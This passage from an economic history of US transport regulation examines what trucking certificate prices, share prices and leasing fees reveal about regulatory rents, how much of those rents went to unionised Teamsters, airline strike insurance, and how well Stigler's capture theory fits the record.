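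The American Trucking Associations estimated in 1974 that certificates were selling for about 15 to 20 per cent of the annual revenue they produced. We can use the formula to calculate from this the excess profit buyers expected, though the answer depends on the return they required.

| Return the buyer required | Yearly excess profit implied, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5–2% |
| 20% | 3–4% |
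| 35% | 5–7% |

The highest rate in the table, an expected return of 35 per cent on the price of the certificate, comes from a 1976 draft by Thomas Gale Moore. Buyers had to file a statement with the ICC estimating what they would have earned if they had owned the certificate in the most recent period, and Moore examined ten of these statements. Kafoglis thought the statements gave too much weight to the near future. Buyers may also have demanded a high return because they feared that reform would make the certificate worthless.

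Moore published his study, *The Beneficiaries of Trucking Regulation*, in 1978. Breen, who wrote about the monopoly value of household movers' certificates in 1977, cites it and a 1981 article by James Frew to support the view that certificate prices reflected truckers' monopoly profits.

### Could something else explain the prices?

In *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking*, Kamerschen and Paul (1978) argued that Kafoglis had drawn much stronger conclusions than his evidence supported, though they did not claim to have proved him wrong. Their objections concerned risk, the way routes fit together, the choice of sales, and competition from other carriers.

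Investors expect a higher return from a riskier business, so a trucker's 12 per cent return might have been fair. Kamerschen and Paul cited Irwin Silberman's comparison of truckers with 87 unregulated industries. The typical unregulated industry scored just over 50 on his index of risk, while three groups of truckers scored between 91 and 137. Truckers also needed more capital for growth.

The index is open to doubt, partly because truckers' rate bureaus had submitted these figures to the ICC to support rate increases. It also measured how far each company's average return differed from its industry's average, and those differences could arise simply because some truckers held better certificates than others.

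But even if trucking was as risky as Silberman thought, risk cannot explain why certificates had a price. Suppose the trucker in Kafoglis's example needed the full 12 per cent to compensate him for risk. His excess profit would then be zero, and so would the value of his certificate. The risk objection does cast doubt on using high accounting profits as evidence of monopoly.

A better explanation is that the price depended on how well the route fit the buyer's existing ones. A certificate that is nearly worthless to one trucker may be valuable to another whose routes it connects. Suppose a trucker could save $3,000 a year on empty trips by adding a route next to his own. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, he would pay up to $30,000 for the certificate, even if rates on both routes only just covered costs.

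Kafoglis had made much the same point himself. He thought that certificates matched the demand for freight less well as they aged, and that truckers traded them partly to adjust their routes. Certificates held for five to ten years had gained about 15 per cent a year after inflation, but those held for more than twenty years had gained only 3 per cent. Truckers were in effect paying each other to get around the ICC's restrictions. He therefore opposed a suggestion by the commission's staff to cap the price of certificates or restrict their sale, which would have made routes even harder to rearrange.

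Still, truckers would not pay for the right to a useful route if anyone could have it for free. If the ICC had given a certificate to every trucker who wanted to join two routes, the trucker in the example would have saved the same $3,000 without paying a competitor for permission. The $30,000 price is therefore a result of regulation, but it is not evidence that shippers were paying rates above cost.

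The complaint about the choice of sales is also fair. The sample is small, at 43 sales, and includes only certificates that found a buyer. According to Kamerschen and Paul, a substantial number of Associated Transport's certificates attracted no bids at the auction, and other truckers advertised theirs without getting a response. The average certificate was therefore worth less than the average certificate sold. This matters most for estimates of the total value of the industry's certificates. Reason, for example, applied the 15 to 20 per cent figure to the $20 billion revenue of the 1,700 largest carriers and concluded that their certificates were worth between $3 billion and $4 billion. That is probably too high, because the percentage came only from certificates that sold.

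Kamerschen and Paul also asked whether buyers might have been paying for a terminal or other property that came with the certificate. They acknowledged that this was not true of the 43 sales, though it may be true of some others.

Their argument that truckers faced plenty of competition was stronger. Customers could buy their own trucks, and most of the routes in the Associated auction already had several carriers. Great Coastal Express paid $1.6 million for the right to carry general freight between New York and Baltimore, Washington and several Virginia cities, although dozens of other truckers already served New York and Baltimore. Like the airlines, these rivals could use up their excess profit by competing on service.

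But if competition had eliminated all of it, Great Coastal would have had little reason to pay $1.6 million to enter. The rate bureaus help explain the purchase, because a newcomer on a crowded route could still expect to charge the rate its competitors had agreed on, and would profit on each load if that rate was above cost. Great Coastal may also have had nearby routes that it wanted to connect.

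Kafoglis had more trouble explaining why certificates kept gaining value. In his example, the trucker reinvests his first year's profit of $9,600. In the second year his excess profit is $1,792 and the certificate is worth $17,920, an increase of 12 per cent. But a buyer who expected this growth would have paid more for the certificate at the start. Kamerschen and Paul objected that prices could keep rising only if truckers repeatedly underestimated their future profits. This is a good criticism of his explanation of the increase, but a certificate that sold for $16,000 and never rose in price would still be evidence of expected rents.

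### Were buyers paying for goodwill?

The price of a certificate may have included payment for goodwill, such as the seller's reputation and relationships with customers. Companies often pay extra for goodwill when they buy another company, and a trucker who bought a certificate might have hoped to keep the seller's customers. Kamerschen and Paul raised a similar doubt, though they did not make this argument directly. They pointed out that the price of a McDonald's franchise rose from $950 in 1956 to about $200,000 in 1975 without any regulator restricting the number of hamburger restaurants.

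The comparison is weak because a McDonald's franchisee buys the use of a famous name, while a trucker's certificate was a government permit to carry certain goods on certain routes. Kafoglis thought goodwill played only a small part, and quoted analysts at Chase Manhattan Bank who considered certificates a different kind of asset. The truckers' lobby also admitted, in a passage quoted by Reason, that carriers "in or near bankruptcy" could sell certificates for far more than their recorded cost. Such firms could not have had much goodwill to sell.

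The fall in certificate prices after 1980 is better evidence. Certificates that had sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars became almost worthless, according to Econlib, after the Motor Carrier Act of that year made them much easier to get. The act did nothing to any trucker's reputation, so prices should have held up if buyers had mainly been paying for goodwill.

Breen argues that the weak economy of 1980 could have lowered the price of a certificate but could not have reduced it to nothing, because the price depends on profits over many years and recessions end. He also reports that Moore testified in November 1981 that certificates were becoming valuable again. By then a new ICC chairman had begun to grant narrower certificates and to question truckers' discounts. A recovery in value at that point is what we would expect if certificates were valuable because they were scarce, though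 Moore, a committed opponent of regulation, was not a neutral witness.

We can't tell from the collapse in certificate prices how much of the old price came from high rates and how much from how well the routes fit the buyer's existing ones, because reform reduced the value of both. Truckers could now undercut each other more easily and add routes without buying out a competitor.

### What did investors think?

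Economists can also estimate the value of protection from share prices, which avoids relying on the certificates that happened to sell. If investors believe a trucking company's profits depend on the ICC keeping out competitors, its shares should fall on news that the ICC or Congress may let more in. *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose 1985) found that trucking shares did fall on such news, and that the declines implied a loss of expected profits worth between 8 and 19 per cent of the firms' total value.

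This supports Kafoglis's main conclusion, and it avoids the problem of unsold certificates because a share price reflects everything the company owns. But the method covers only firms with publicly traded shares, which excludes thousands of small truckers. It may also miss part of the loss, since investors who guessed that reform was coming would have sold before the announcement.

### What did drivers pay to use someone else's certificate?

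Owner-operators who leased themselves and their trucks to a carrier with a certificate gave up part of the revenue from each load. If some of that money was a charge for using the certificate, that charge was a rental price that can be compared with the certificate's sale price.

GAO's *ICC Needs To Eliminate Improper Leasing Practices By Certificated Motor Carriers* (1980) compared these fees with those of truck brokers, who found loads for drivers hauling goods exempt from regulation. The brokers usually charged 10 to 15 per cent of a load's revenue, while carriers with certificates usually kept at least 25 per cent. In 1979 leasing accounted for 31 per cent of the miles driven by the larger carriers, and for almost 92 per cent among household movers.

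The gap was at least 10 percentage points. This looks like a large rent, but the carriers said they provided more services and had costs that brokers did not, such as filing rates with the ICC and inspecting trucks for safety. GAO could not determine whether this justified the gap, because neither group kept accounts that showed the cost of each service. Fewer than half of the brokers it surveyed gave usable answers.

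Some brokers in its survey also handled regulated freight, which allows a closer comparison. The average broker's fee, without a cash advance or a trailer, was 15 per cent on a regulated load and 10 per cent on an exempt one. This suggests that regulation added about 5 percentage points when the same kind of business arranged the load. The difference may not be pure rent, since 65 per cent of brokers regularly provided safety inspections for regulated loads, compared with 26 per cent for exempt ones.

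The sale prices are another reason to think that most of the gap covered services and other costs. If a carrier could collect 10 per cent of revenue every year just for lending its certificate, a buyer who required a 10 per cent return should have been willing to pay a full year's revenue for it. Certificates actually sold for 15 to 20 per cent of a year's revenue. Even a buyer who required a 35 per cent return should have been willing to pay more than that.

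GAO also checked whether carriers that leased more earned more. It found that in 1978, carriers that used owner-operators for less than 5 per cent of their miles earned 87 cents per hundred ton-miles, while those that used them for over 90 per cent earned 27 cents. But owner-operators mostly hauled full truckloads at low rates, while company drivers handled the smaller shipments that paid better, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a certificate was worth.

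In its comments on the report, the ICC pointed out that a driver who keeps a smaller share of a higher rate may be no worse off. Suppose a load pays $1,000 under regulation but would pay $850 without it (the figures are invented). The driver gets $750 after a carrier takes 25 per cent of the regulated rate, and $748 after a broker takes 12 per cent of the lower one. In that case the carrier's extra income comes from the shipper, not the driver. The commission itself suggested that the higher fees might include "excess profits", which GAO said it could neither prove nor disprove.

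### What did the price leave out?

The buyer of a certificate would pay only for profits he expected to keep. If a trucker spent the extra money from high rates on wages, that money added nothing to the value of his certificate.

Breen reports that, according to several studies, regulated rates would have had to fall by about 20 per cent to reach a competitive level. This can be consistent with the certificate prices if truckers kept only a small part of the difference. Suppose a trucker has revenue of $1 million a year and would receive $800,000 for the same work in a competitive market. If above-market wages take $110,000 of the difference, and detours and empty trips take another $70,000, the owner is left with $20,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, his certificate is worth $200,000, or 20 per cent of revenue, in line with the industry's own estimate. The certificate's price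 reflects only the owner's $20,000 a year, while regulation costs shippers $200,000 a year.

The split between wages and waste in this example is a guess, but drivers did receive a large share. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, estimated that union drivers lost between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year in wages after reform. By comparison, a 10 per cent return on the certificates, which Reason valued at $3 billion to $4 billion, would be $300 million to $400 million a year.

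In an extreme case, a certificate could be worth nothing even though customers were paying far too much. In the earlier example of the route between Kansas City and Denver, Airlines A and B kept adding flights until they earned only a normal return. A certificate for that route would have had no value to a buyer, but passengers would still have been paying $40 for a trip that could have cost $30.

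The threat of reform also lowered prices. Suppose the buyer of Kafoglis's certificate is sure of the first year's $1,600 but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year after that that Congress will end the excess profits permanently. He must allow for both the 10 per cent return he requires and the 10 per cent risk, so he will pay only $8,000 instead of $16,000, even though shippers are still paying for the same excess profit.

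### Who lost when the certificates became worthless?

Capitalisation meant that the person who gained from regulation was often not the one who lost when it ended. The buyer in the earlier example paid $96,000 for a business earning $9,600 a year. After reform, competition reduces his profit to $8,000, which is a fair return on his trucks alone. The certificate, for which he paid $16,000, is now worthless, so he has lost a sixth of his investment, or a third of his own money if he borrowed half the price. He never earned more than a normal return, and the trucker who sold him the certificate keeps the $16,000.

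The economist Gordon Tullock described this problem in 1975 and called it the transitional gains trap. When a government creates a privilege, the people who hold it at the time gain. Later owners have to pay for it, so they earn no more than they would elsewhere. But they would lose heavily if the government took it away, so they fight to keep it. The public goes on paying because ending the policy would hurt people who bought in good faith.

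The truckers' accounts show how much some of them had paid. In July 1980, carriers listed certificates on their books at $785 million. By October the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, had concluded that reform had "permanently and substantially impaired" their value, and in December it told carriers to write them off. The 100 largest carriers wrote off $431.5 million in the second half of the year. Consolidated Freightways wrote off $33.9 million, and Yellow Freight $30.9 million.

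These write-offs covered only what the carriers had paid for their certificates. If Reason's estimate of the total value is roughly right, the $785 million was between a fifth and a quarter of it. The rest belonged to firms that had received their certificates from the ICC or bought them when they were cheap, and those firms mainly lost a gain they had not yet collected. By this measure, Tullock's trap did not apply to most of the value that disappeared. But an investor who bought shares in an old trucking company in 1975 had also paid for its certificates through the share price, and that payment would not appear on the company's books. More people had therefore paid for protection than the write-offs suggest.

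Truckers asked for tax relief. Leech (1981), in *Motor Carrier Act of 1980*, examined how courts had treated earlier attempts to deduct the loss of a monopoly from taxable income, and argued for compensating the companies. One difficulty was that certificate owners had lost their protection from competitors but could still run trucks. The best argument for relief was that the ICC had approved purchases of certificates, and buyers had reasonably relied on a system that had lasted more than forty years. The argument against it was that shippers had paid high rates for just as long, and many would have to pay again as taxpayers.

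According to Breen, truckers' earnings for 1981 included a substantial tax deduction for the lost value of their certificates. Since taxpayers can ordinarily deduct no more than they paid for an asset, this would have helped firms that had bought their certificates but done little for those that had received them free under the grandfather clause.

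## How much of the gain went to unionised workers?

Union truck drivers probably received more of the gain from regulation than the owners of trucking firms did. In the best-known estimate, the drivers' share was over two-thirds. That estimate counts the fall in their pay after reform as the amount regulation had added, but economists disagree about how much of the fall had other causes. The evidence for airlines is weaker.

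### How the Teamsters used the ICC's rules

A union that raises wages in a competitive industry usually loses members, because customers move to firms that pay less. *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* (Rose, 1988) puts labour at 60 per cent of a trucking firm's operating costs and nonunion wages at 25 to 35 per cent below union ones. A nonunion carrier with the same trucks could therefore operate for 15 to 21 per cent less. Under regulation, it often could not get the certificate it needed to use this advantage, and the rate bureaus discouraged existing carriers from cutting rates.

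The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, still had to keep unionised carriers from competing on wages. Its president, James Hoffa, did this by centralising negotiations, and in 1964 the union signed the National Master Freight Agreement. Pay for general freight then varied little between regions. At its peak the agreement directly covered between 300,000 and 500,000 workers, and many carriers outside the employers' federation signed or copied it. Belzer (1994) explains in *Paying the Toll* that carriers had to compete on efficiency and service instead of wages. When a new contract raised wages, the unionised carriers in a rate bureau faced similar increases and so had the same reason to want higher rates.

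The ICC's standard for rates gave employers less reason to resist costlier labour contracts. The commission looked at the operating ratio, which is expenses divided by revenue, and considered 93 per cent healthy. Suppose a carrier spends $93 and takes in $100. If a new contract raises its expenses to $102.30, the same ratio allows revenue of $110, and the carrier's margin rises from $7 to $7.70. However, the standard did not guarantee that carriers would reach this ratio, and according to Belzer, the larger carriers as a group never did as well as 93 per cent in the 45 years he examined.

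The union also could not stop shippers from buying their own trucks. The Teamsters were already losing jobs before reform began. The number of workers under the national agreement fell throughout the 1970s as freight moved to private trucks and cheaper carriers.

### Dividing the gain between owners and drivers

Moore's 1978 study of who benefited from trucking regulation found that owners and Teamsters shared the gains. Certificate and share prices give some idea of the owners' part, but the drivers' part is harder to measure because a driver cannot sell a union job.

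Rose got around this in her 1987 study by measuring how union pay changed when the protection ended. She used survey data on individual drivers to compare union members with nonunion drivers and with truck drivers outside the regulated industry. Union drivers in regulated trucking earned 50 per cent more than nonunion ones before reform and 27 per cent more afterwards. Their real wages, adjusted for differences between workers, fell by 20 per cent between 1973–75 and 1983–85.

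A fall in the union wage premium can be used to estimate past rents. In the following example, the premiums of 50 per cent before reform and 27 per cent after it are real, but the other inputs are invented. Suppose a nonunion driver earns $20,000 a year, while a union driver earns $30,000 before reform and $25,400 after it, a loss of $4,600. If there are 250,000 union drivers, they lose $1.15 billion a year between them. If owners also lose $400 million a year in profits, the total rent was $1.55 billion a year, and the drivers had been getting 74 per cent of it.

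Rose concluded from her estimate of the drivers' losses that union workers had taken more than two-thirds of the industry's rents. Belzer puts the range across this and related studies at 66 to 75 per cent. Rose found no significant gain for nonunion drivers or for those outside the regulated industry, so regulation seems to have helped Teamsters rather than truck drivers in general.

The calculation counts only the part of the union premium that disappeared. It understates the drivers' share if some of the remaining 27 per cent also came from regulation, which Congress had not fully abolished, and overstates that share if something other than reform reduced union pay.

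### What else could have reduced union pay?

The recession of the early 1980s is the most obvious alternative explanation. The Teamsters accepted an unprecedented wage freeze in 1982, and a new agreement in 1985 allowed lower pay for part-time workers and new hires. Rose attributes the freeze to both nonunion competition and the recession.

Hirsch (1988) provides good evidence that the recession was not the main cause. Using the Current Population Survey for 1973 to 1985, he found that nonunion drivers' earnings closely followed those of similar nonunion workers across the economy. The gap between union and nonunion drivers narrowed mainly among carriers that the ICC had regulated, and in regions with the most nonunion trucking. A recession alone would probably have narrowed the gap among other carriers and in other regions too.

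The railroads also had strong unions, and Congress deregulated them in the same year as trucking, but few nonunion railroads appeared. Railroad workers' real hourly earnings rose by 20 per cent between 1975 and 1985, although the large railroads cut their workforce by 8 per cent a year after 1980. This suggests that the Teamsters' main problem was new nonunion competitors. The comparison is imperfect, since railroad workers had a more favourable labour law and the railroads' finances were improving.

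The choice of starting year can also exaggerate the fall. Moore (1983), in *Rail and Truck Reform*, reported that pay for hourly-paid drivers and helpers had fallen by about 19 per cent since 1977. His index was 100 in 1975, 88 in 1976, 114 in 1977 and 92 in each year from 1978 to 1981. Measured from 1975, the fall was only 8 per cent, and it was complete by 1978, before most of the new firms arrived. Rose's comparison of two three-year periods is less sensitive to a single unusual year.

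### Did the union premium really shrink?

Data from trucking firms seem to contradict the surveys of drivers. Belzer compared average pay at large general-freight carriers and found that the union premium rose from 14.1 per cent in 1977 to 24.3 per cent in 1990. Pay fell by 28.6 per cent at nonunion carriers and by 19.6 per cent at union ones. *Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry*, another study of firm data, also found that deregulation affected pay much more at nonunion firms than at the union firms that survived.

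Part of the contradiction arises because many union firms did not survive. Hirsch (1993) reports in *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings* that union membership in the part of the industry that the ICC had regulated fell from about 60 per cent of drivers in the 1970s to about 25 per cent by 1990. A driver whose employer closed and who then took a nonunion job could have lost the whole premium, and that loss does not appear in pay at the union firms that remained.

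The kind of freight also mattered. Most of the new nonunion firms were truckload carriers, which take one customer's full load straight to its destination. A newcomer to that business needs little more than a truck and a customer. Less-than-truckload carriers are harder to imitate because they combine small shipments and sort them at terminals. The table gives average pay per mile in 1991, from Belzer's survey of general-freight carriers.

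| Type of carrier | Union | Nonunion | Union premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less-than-truckload | 35.8¢ | 26.8¢ | 34% |
| Truckload | 28.4¢ | 23.1¢ | 23% |

(Only eight of the truckload carriers were unionised, so their average is less reliable.)

Burks and Guy (2012), in *What Are Over-the-Road Truckers Paid For?*, compared long-distance drivers' earnings before and after reform in truckload and less-than-truckload trucking. In truckload, union coverage and the union premium both fell sharply. In less-than-truckload, coverage fell slowly and the premium did not fall, although they read Rose's theory as predicting that it would. They think the union could still bargain for a share of what a carrier earned from its network of terminals.

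This makes Rose's estimate less reliable for less-than-truckload drivers, because if their premium survived open competition, the ICC's limits on entry cannot have been its only cause. Her account fits truckload drivers much better.

Manhattan Institute's *Despite Biased Reporting, Deregulated Trucking has been a Resounding Success* acknowledges that drivers' average real pay fell from around $78,000 in 1976 to $41,000 in 2016, but objects that the average ignores the split between the two kinds of work. The objection is fair, since an average can fall when low-paid jobs multiply, even if no one's pay is cut. But many of the new jobs replaced better-paid union ones, so the addition of low-paid jobs does not fully explain the fall.

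### Rent or decent pay?

Belzer argues that economists were wrong to call all of the lost wages rent. He thinks much of the old union wage was a compensating differential, extra pay that attracts better workers or makes up for danger and inconvenience. His study was for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, and two Teamsters researchers commented on it.

He calculates that average earnings in trucking fell by 26.8 per cent after inflation between 1978 and 1990, or nearly $6,700 a year in 1982–84 dollars. Other manufacturing and service workers lost an average of $1,900. Pay per mile also understates the decline, because most nonunion truckload drivers loaded and unloaded without pay and spent many unpaid hours waiting. Carriers have little reason to avoid wasting time they don't pay for, so some of the savings for shippers may have come from drivers' unpaid work.

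Belzer goes further and claims that 83 per cent of the benefit from deregulation was a transfer from trucking workers to manufacturers and other shippers. He starts with a Brookings Institution estimate that shippers gained about $6.5 billion a year, 83 per cent of it from lower rates, and attributes all of the lower rates to lower pay. To support this, he calculates that shippers gained $94 billion between 1978 and 1990 while trucking employees lost $77 billion.

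For the second figure, he attributes the whole fall in pay to deregulation, although real wages were also falling in manufacturing. In his table, subtracting the manufacturing workers' loss reduces the cumulative loss per trucking employee from about $54,000 to $39,000. The total loss would then be roughly $56 billion, or 59 per cent of the shippers' gain. That is still a large transfer, but the rest of the gain could have come from other sources, such as fewer detours and lower profits.

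Following the same drivers from one year to the next can test whether union drivers earned more because they were better drivers. A driver's skill stays about the same when he moves between a union job and a nonunion one, so the change in his pay should mostly reflect the job. Hirsch did this for 1983 to 1990 and found far smaller union premiums than he got by comparing different drivers. He guessed that about half the premium from comparing different drivers in those years was payment for quality. That share may be too high, because drivers who misreport their union status look as if they have changed jobs, which shrinks the premium estimated from job changes.

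Hirsch's result supports Belzer, but it weakens Rose's estimate less than it might seem to. It concerns the premium that remained after reform, whereas Rose calculated past rents from the part of the premium that had disappeared. Driver quality could explain that loss only if the quality of union drivers had fallen by 1985. Belzer's evidence of a decline is mostly complaints from trucking executives, and he thinks the problem was worst at nonunion firms.

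Belzer also points to the shortage of truckload drivers in the early 1990s. If pay had only fallen from an inflated level to a normal one, carriers should still have been able to find enough drivers. The shortage suggests that some nonunion carriers were paying too little for the hours and conditions they offered. It does not show that they had to pay the old union wage, since a much smaller raise might have attracted enough drivers.

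If high wages had made driving safer, accidents should have become more common as pay fell. Instead, the fatal accident rate fell by 40 per cent between 1978 and 1989, according to federal figures cited by Moore. The decline weakens Belzer's argument about safety without refuting it, because better vehicles and more inspections could have hidden some harm caused by tired or inexperienced drivers.

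Part of the disagreement is about fairness, which wage data cannot settle. Someone may consider a wage decent for a hard job even if it is above the competitive level. Either way, shippers paid for the higher wages, and nonunion drivers earned less because the ICC kept them out of better-paid work.

### Why the airline evidence is weaker

The big airlines also had strong unions, and labour made up a much larger share of their costs than of Air California's. Some of the difference was probably rent. But an airline with half-empty planes needs more crew per passenger, so workers may have gained from regulation through extra jobs as well as higher pay.

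Pilots also had federal protection before the Board existed. Cohen (2000), in *David L. Behncke, The Airline Pilots, and the New Deal*, describes a National Labor Board decision that Congress wrote into the Air Mail Act of 1934. The decision set a pay formula that guaranteed pilots a major share of the productivity gains from better aircraft. High pilot pay is therefore not good evidence of rent from the entry limits Congress introduced in 1938, though those limits may have helped airlines afford it.

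In one important case the Board strengthened the airlines against their unions. In 1958 American, Capital, Eastern, Pan American, TWA and United signed the Mutual Aid Pact, a form of strike insurance. According to Bazelon, the judge who heard a later challenge by airline employees, when one airline was on strike the others paid it the extra revenue they earned as a result, minus their added costs. If United took in an additional $1 million because American was on strike, and spent $600,000 carrying the extra passengers, it would pay American $400,000.

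A strike puts pressure on an airline partly because its rivals profit from its absence. Under the pact, the rivals handed that profit to the struck airline. Later versions also required them to pay a share of its normal operating expenses, which after 1969 could reach half in the first part of a strike.

Time reported that the Board tentatively approved the pact as "not adverse to the public interest", provided that passengers from the struck airline could travel on any available airline, not just members of the pact. The employees told Bazelon's court that the pact violated labour and antitrust law. If the Board had simply been helping airlines and unions share the gains from high fares, it would have had little reason to approve the pact.

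But the pact seems to have had little effect on pay. *Does strike insurance matter?* found no statistically significant effect on the earnings of flight attendants or mechanics, and a barely significant 3 per cent reduction for pilots. Unterberger and Koziara (1980), in *The Demise of Airline Strike Insurance*, concluded that the pact had led to longer strikes and rising payments "but little else".

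The pilots' union, ALPA, got rid of the pact through an amendment to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. ALPA's *Legislative and Political Report* explains that earlier attempts at outright repeal had failed, so the union asked for restrictions that would make the pact useless to the airlines. The current law, for example, limits payments to eight weeks and to 60 per cent of a struck airline's direct operating expenses.

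The same act therefore exposed the airlines to cheaper competitors and took away their strike insurance. If the insurance had been holding wages down, removing it would have offset some of the effect of competition on pay after 1978. But the estimated effect of the insurance on wages is too small for its removal to have offset much.

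## How well does Stigler's theory fit the record?

George Stigler's theory fits trucking well, the airlines only partly and the railroads badly. It explains why the ICC and the CAB kept newcomers out, but not why railroads went bankrupt under a commission that Stigler thought was serving them. Other economists later revised the theory to allow for regulators who favour several groups at once. Their versions fit more of the facts but are harder to prove wrong.

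### Capture before Stigler

Political scientists had described something like capture almost twenty years earlier. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, argued that the commission had come to depend on the railroads for political support and was losing its vigour. (Marasmus is a medical term for wasting away.) He proposed moving its regulatory work to the Department of Commerce, under the general guidance of the Secretary, which would have ended the commissioners' independence from the President. He restated the proposal in *The ICC Re-Examined*.

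In 1955 Marver Bernstein turned this into a general account of how agencies change over time. A new agency has a clear mission and public support. Then the public loses interest while the industry keeps paying attention, and the agency gradually comes to see problems as the industry does.

Posner (1974) objected in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that an industry strong enough to take over an agency should have been strong enough to stop Congress from creating it. The idea that agencies are captured as they age also fits the two commissions poorly. Congress strengthened the ICC against the railroads in 1906, when the commission was nearly twenty years old, while the CAB protected existing airlines from the start. An agency's age also doesn't indicate which industry it will favour when it regulates several, as the ICC did with railroads, truckers and barges.

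The suspicion of capture was older still, as Olney's letter of 1892 shows. In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a 2021 essay collection, Karthik Ramanna cites a history by William Novak suggesting that people understood the danger long before Stigler. On this view, the Chicago economists' real novelty was to popularise deregulation as the remedy. Stigler himself did not propose deregulation in his 1971 article, but concluded that the only way to get a different commission is to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for their services to the carriers.

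### Stigler's argument

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, began with the power to coerce, which a government has and even the largest company lacks. He argued that an industry can use this power to become more profitable, and that as a rule industries acquire regulation for that purpose. He listed four favours they might seek:

- Cash. The airlines received $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies up to 1968, in some cases without carrying any mail.
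- Control over the entry of new firms.
- Measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products. Railroads wanted limits on trucks, and airlines supported federal subsidies for airports.
- Price-fixing with the force of law.

Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer entry control to cash, which it might have to share with new firms. Posner replied that the government could limit payments to firms that existed on a certain date. The CAB subsidized airlines for years while keeping new airlines out. Stigler's reasoning therefore explains why an industry that receives cash would also want entry control, but is a less convincing reason to choose one over the other.

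Entry control alone does not always secure the rent. Stigler pointed out that truckers with certificates could still compete by adding trucks, so they needed fixed prices too.

Why voters put up with this is harder to explain. Suppose a rule costs 10 million air passengers $5 a year each and gives ten airlines $4 million each (the figures are invented). The passengers lose $50 million and the airlines gain $40 million, so the country is $10 million worse off. But no passenger will spend an afternoon studying air fares to save $5, while each airline can afford lawyers and campaign contributions. Even a passenger who knew about the rule could not vote on it separately, because an election covers every issue at once.

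Politicians need votes and money. A representative who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten well-funded efforts to replace him. The many people he had saved from small losses would hardly notice and would do too little to keep him in office.

This argument assumes that firms can organise. Each firm benefits from a favourable law whether or not it helped to pay for the lobbying, so each is tempted to let others pay. Stigler guessed that industries with a few large firms would find it easier to raise the money. By that reasoning, trucking should have been among the industries least successful at lobbying, since most of its firms in the 1930s had a single employee.

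Posner suggested reasons why an industry like that might succeed anyway. Its firms are too numerous to fix prices privately, so they need the government more, and they have more votes. And if ten firms can raise $10,000 by paying $1,000 each, ten thousand firms can raise the same amount by paying $1 each. These are fair points, but they let the theory explain success in an industry of almost any size. Posner admitted that the theory was still "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it".

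Stigler did not expect an industry to get everything it wanted. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to get a larger share of the benefits than their size would suggest. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Regulation also brings expensive hearings and delays, and it gives a say to powerful outsiders, such as the people who object when a railroad wants to abandon an unprofitable line.

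### Stigler's own evidence

Stigler's simplest evidence was the number of truckers. The number of interstate carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 16,003 in 1967, although trucks were carrying far more freight and the ICC received more than 85,000 new applications in between. (About 7 per cent of these carriers transported passengers.)

Stigler called this a steady decline, but about nine-tenths of it had happened by mid-1956, and the number then stayed close to 16,000. The decline also does not prove that the ICC was keeping firms out, since an unregulated industry can also consolidate. It is stronger evidence when combined with the high prices that truckers paid for each other's certificates.

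His more ambitious test concerned the weight limits that states set for trucks in 1932–33. He expected states with many farm trucks to allow heavier loads, because farmers had political influence. He expected tighter limits where railroads carried freight only short distances, since trucks competed best on short trips. Finally, he expected the public to accept heavier trucks where the roads could bear them. His equation was:

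Weight limit = a + b × farm trucks + c × rail haul + d × road quality

The table gives the coefficients, with the limit in thousands of pounds, and their t-values in brackets. A t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error. By convention, a t-value above about 2 means that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Four-wheel trucks | Six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12.28 (4.87) | 10.34 (1.57) |
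| Trucks on farms per 1,000 farm workers | 0.0336 (3.99) | 0.0437 (2.01) |
| Average rail haul in miles | 0.0287 (2.77) | 0.0788 (2.97) |
| Percentage of roads with a high-quality surface | 0.2641 (about 3.0) | 0.2528 (1.15) |
| Number of states | 48 | 46 |
| Share of variation explained | 50% | 24% |

Vermont and Wyoming had almost the same number of trucks per farm worker, and both had few good roads. But the average rail haul was 110 miles in Vermont and 287 in Wyoming. The equation for four-wheel trucks predicts a weight limit of about 20,500 pounds in Vermont and 25,000 in Wyoming. The actual limits were 20,000 and 27,000.

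Stigler wrote that all three explanations were statistically significant, but that is true only for four-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, the t-value for road quality is only 1.15, so the apparent effect could easily be chance. Road quality is the one factor he attributed to the public at large. In the four-wheel equation, its effect is about as clear as that of the railroads' interest, so even Stigler's best result is consistent with the public interest having some influence.

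Daniel Carpenter raises another objection, which Carrigan and Coglianese summarise. In a thinly populated state, goods travel farther by rail, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people. Long rail hauls and high weight limits for trucks could therefore occur together without any lobbying by railroads. Wyoming was much more thinly populated than Vermont, so the example above fits this explanation just as well.

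Stigler had more direct evidence from Texas and Louisiana. Both states limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Neither safety nor road damage seems to justify the difference. The evidence shows railroads using state law against truckers, but it doesn't directly show whether the ICC or the CAB served the firms it regulated.

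Stigler also compared when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, but conceded that those results were "not robust". By 1974 Posner knew of only three studies that had tested this theory specifically, and thought only the one on truck weights clearly supported it.

### Can a regulator serve several groups?

Posner's *Taxation by Regulation*, published the same year as Stigler's article, proposed that regulation can work as a hidden tax. Suppose Congress wants a small town to keep an air service that loses $1 million a year. It could raise taxes and pay an airline to fly there. Or a regulator could protect the airline from competition on a busy route and expect it to spend $1 million of the extra revenue on the town. Passengers on the busy route then pay for the town's flights, but the cost never appears in the government's budget.

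Some rules that an ordinary cartel would not want, such as the duty to serve all customers and the need for permission to abandon a line, make sense if regulation benefits some customers as well as the firms. On this account, politically effective customers get better service or lower prices, the firms get some monopoly profit, and unorganised consumers pay for both. This explanation fits the railroads' money-losing lines better than it fits the airlines, which still needed open subsidies to serve many small towns.

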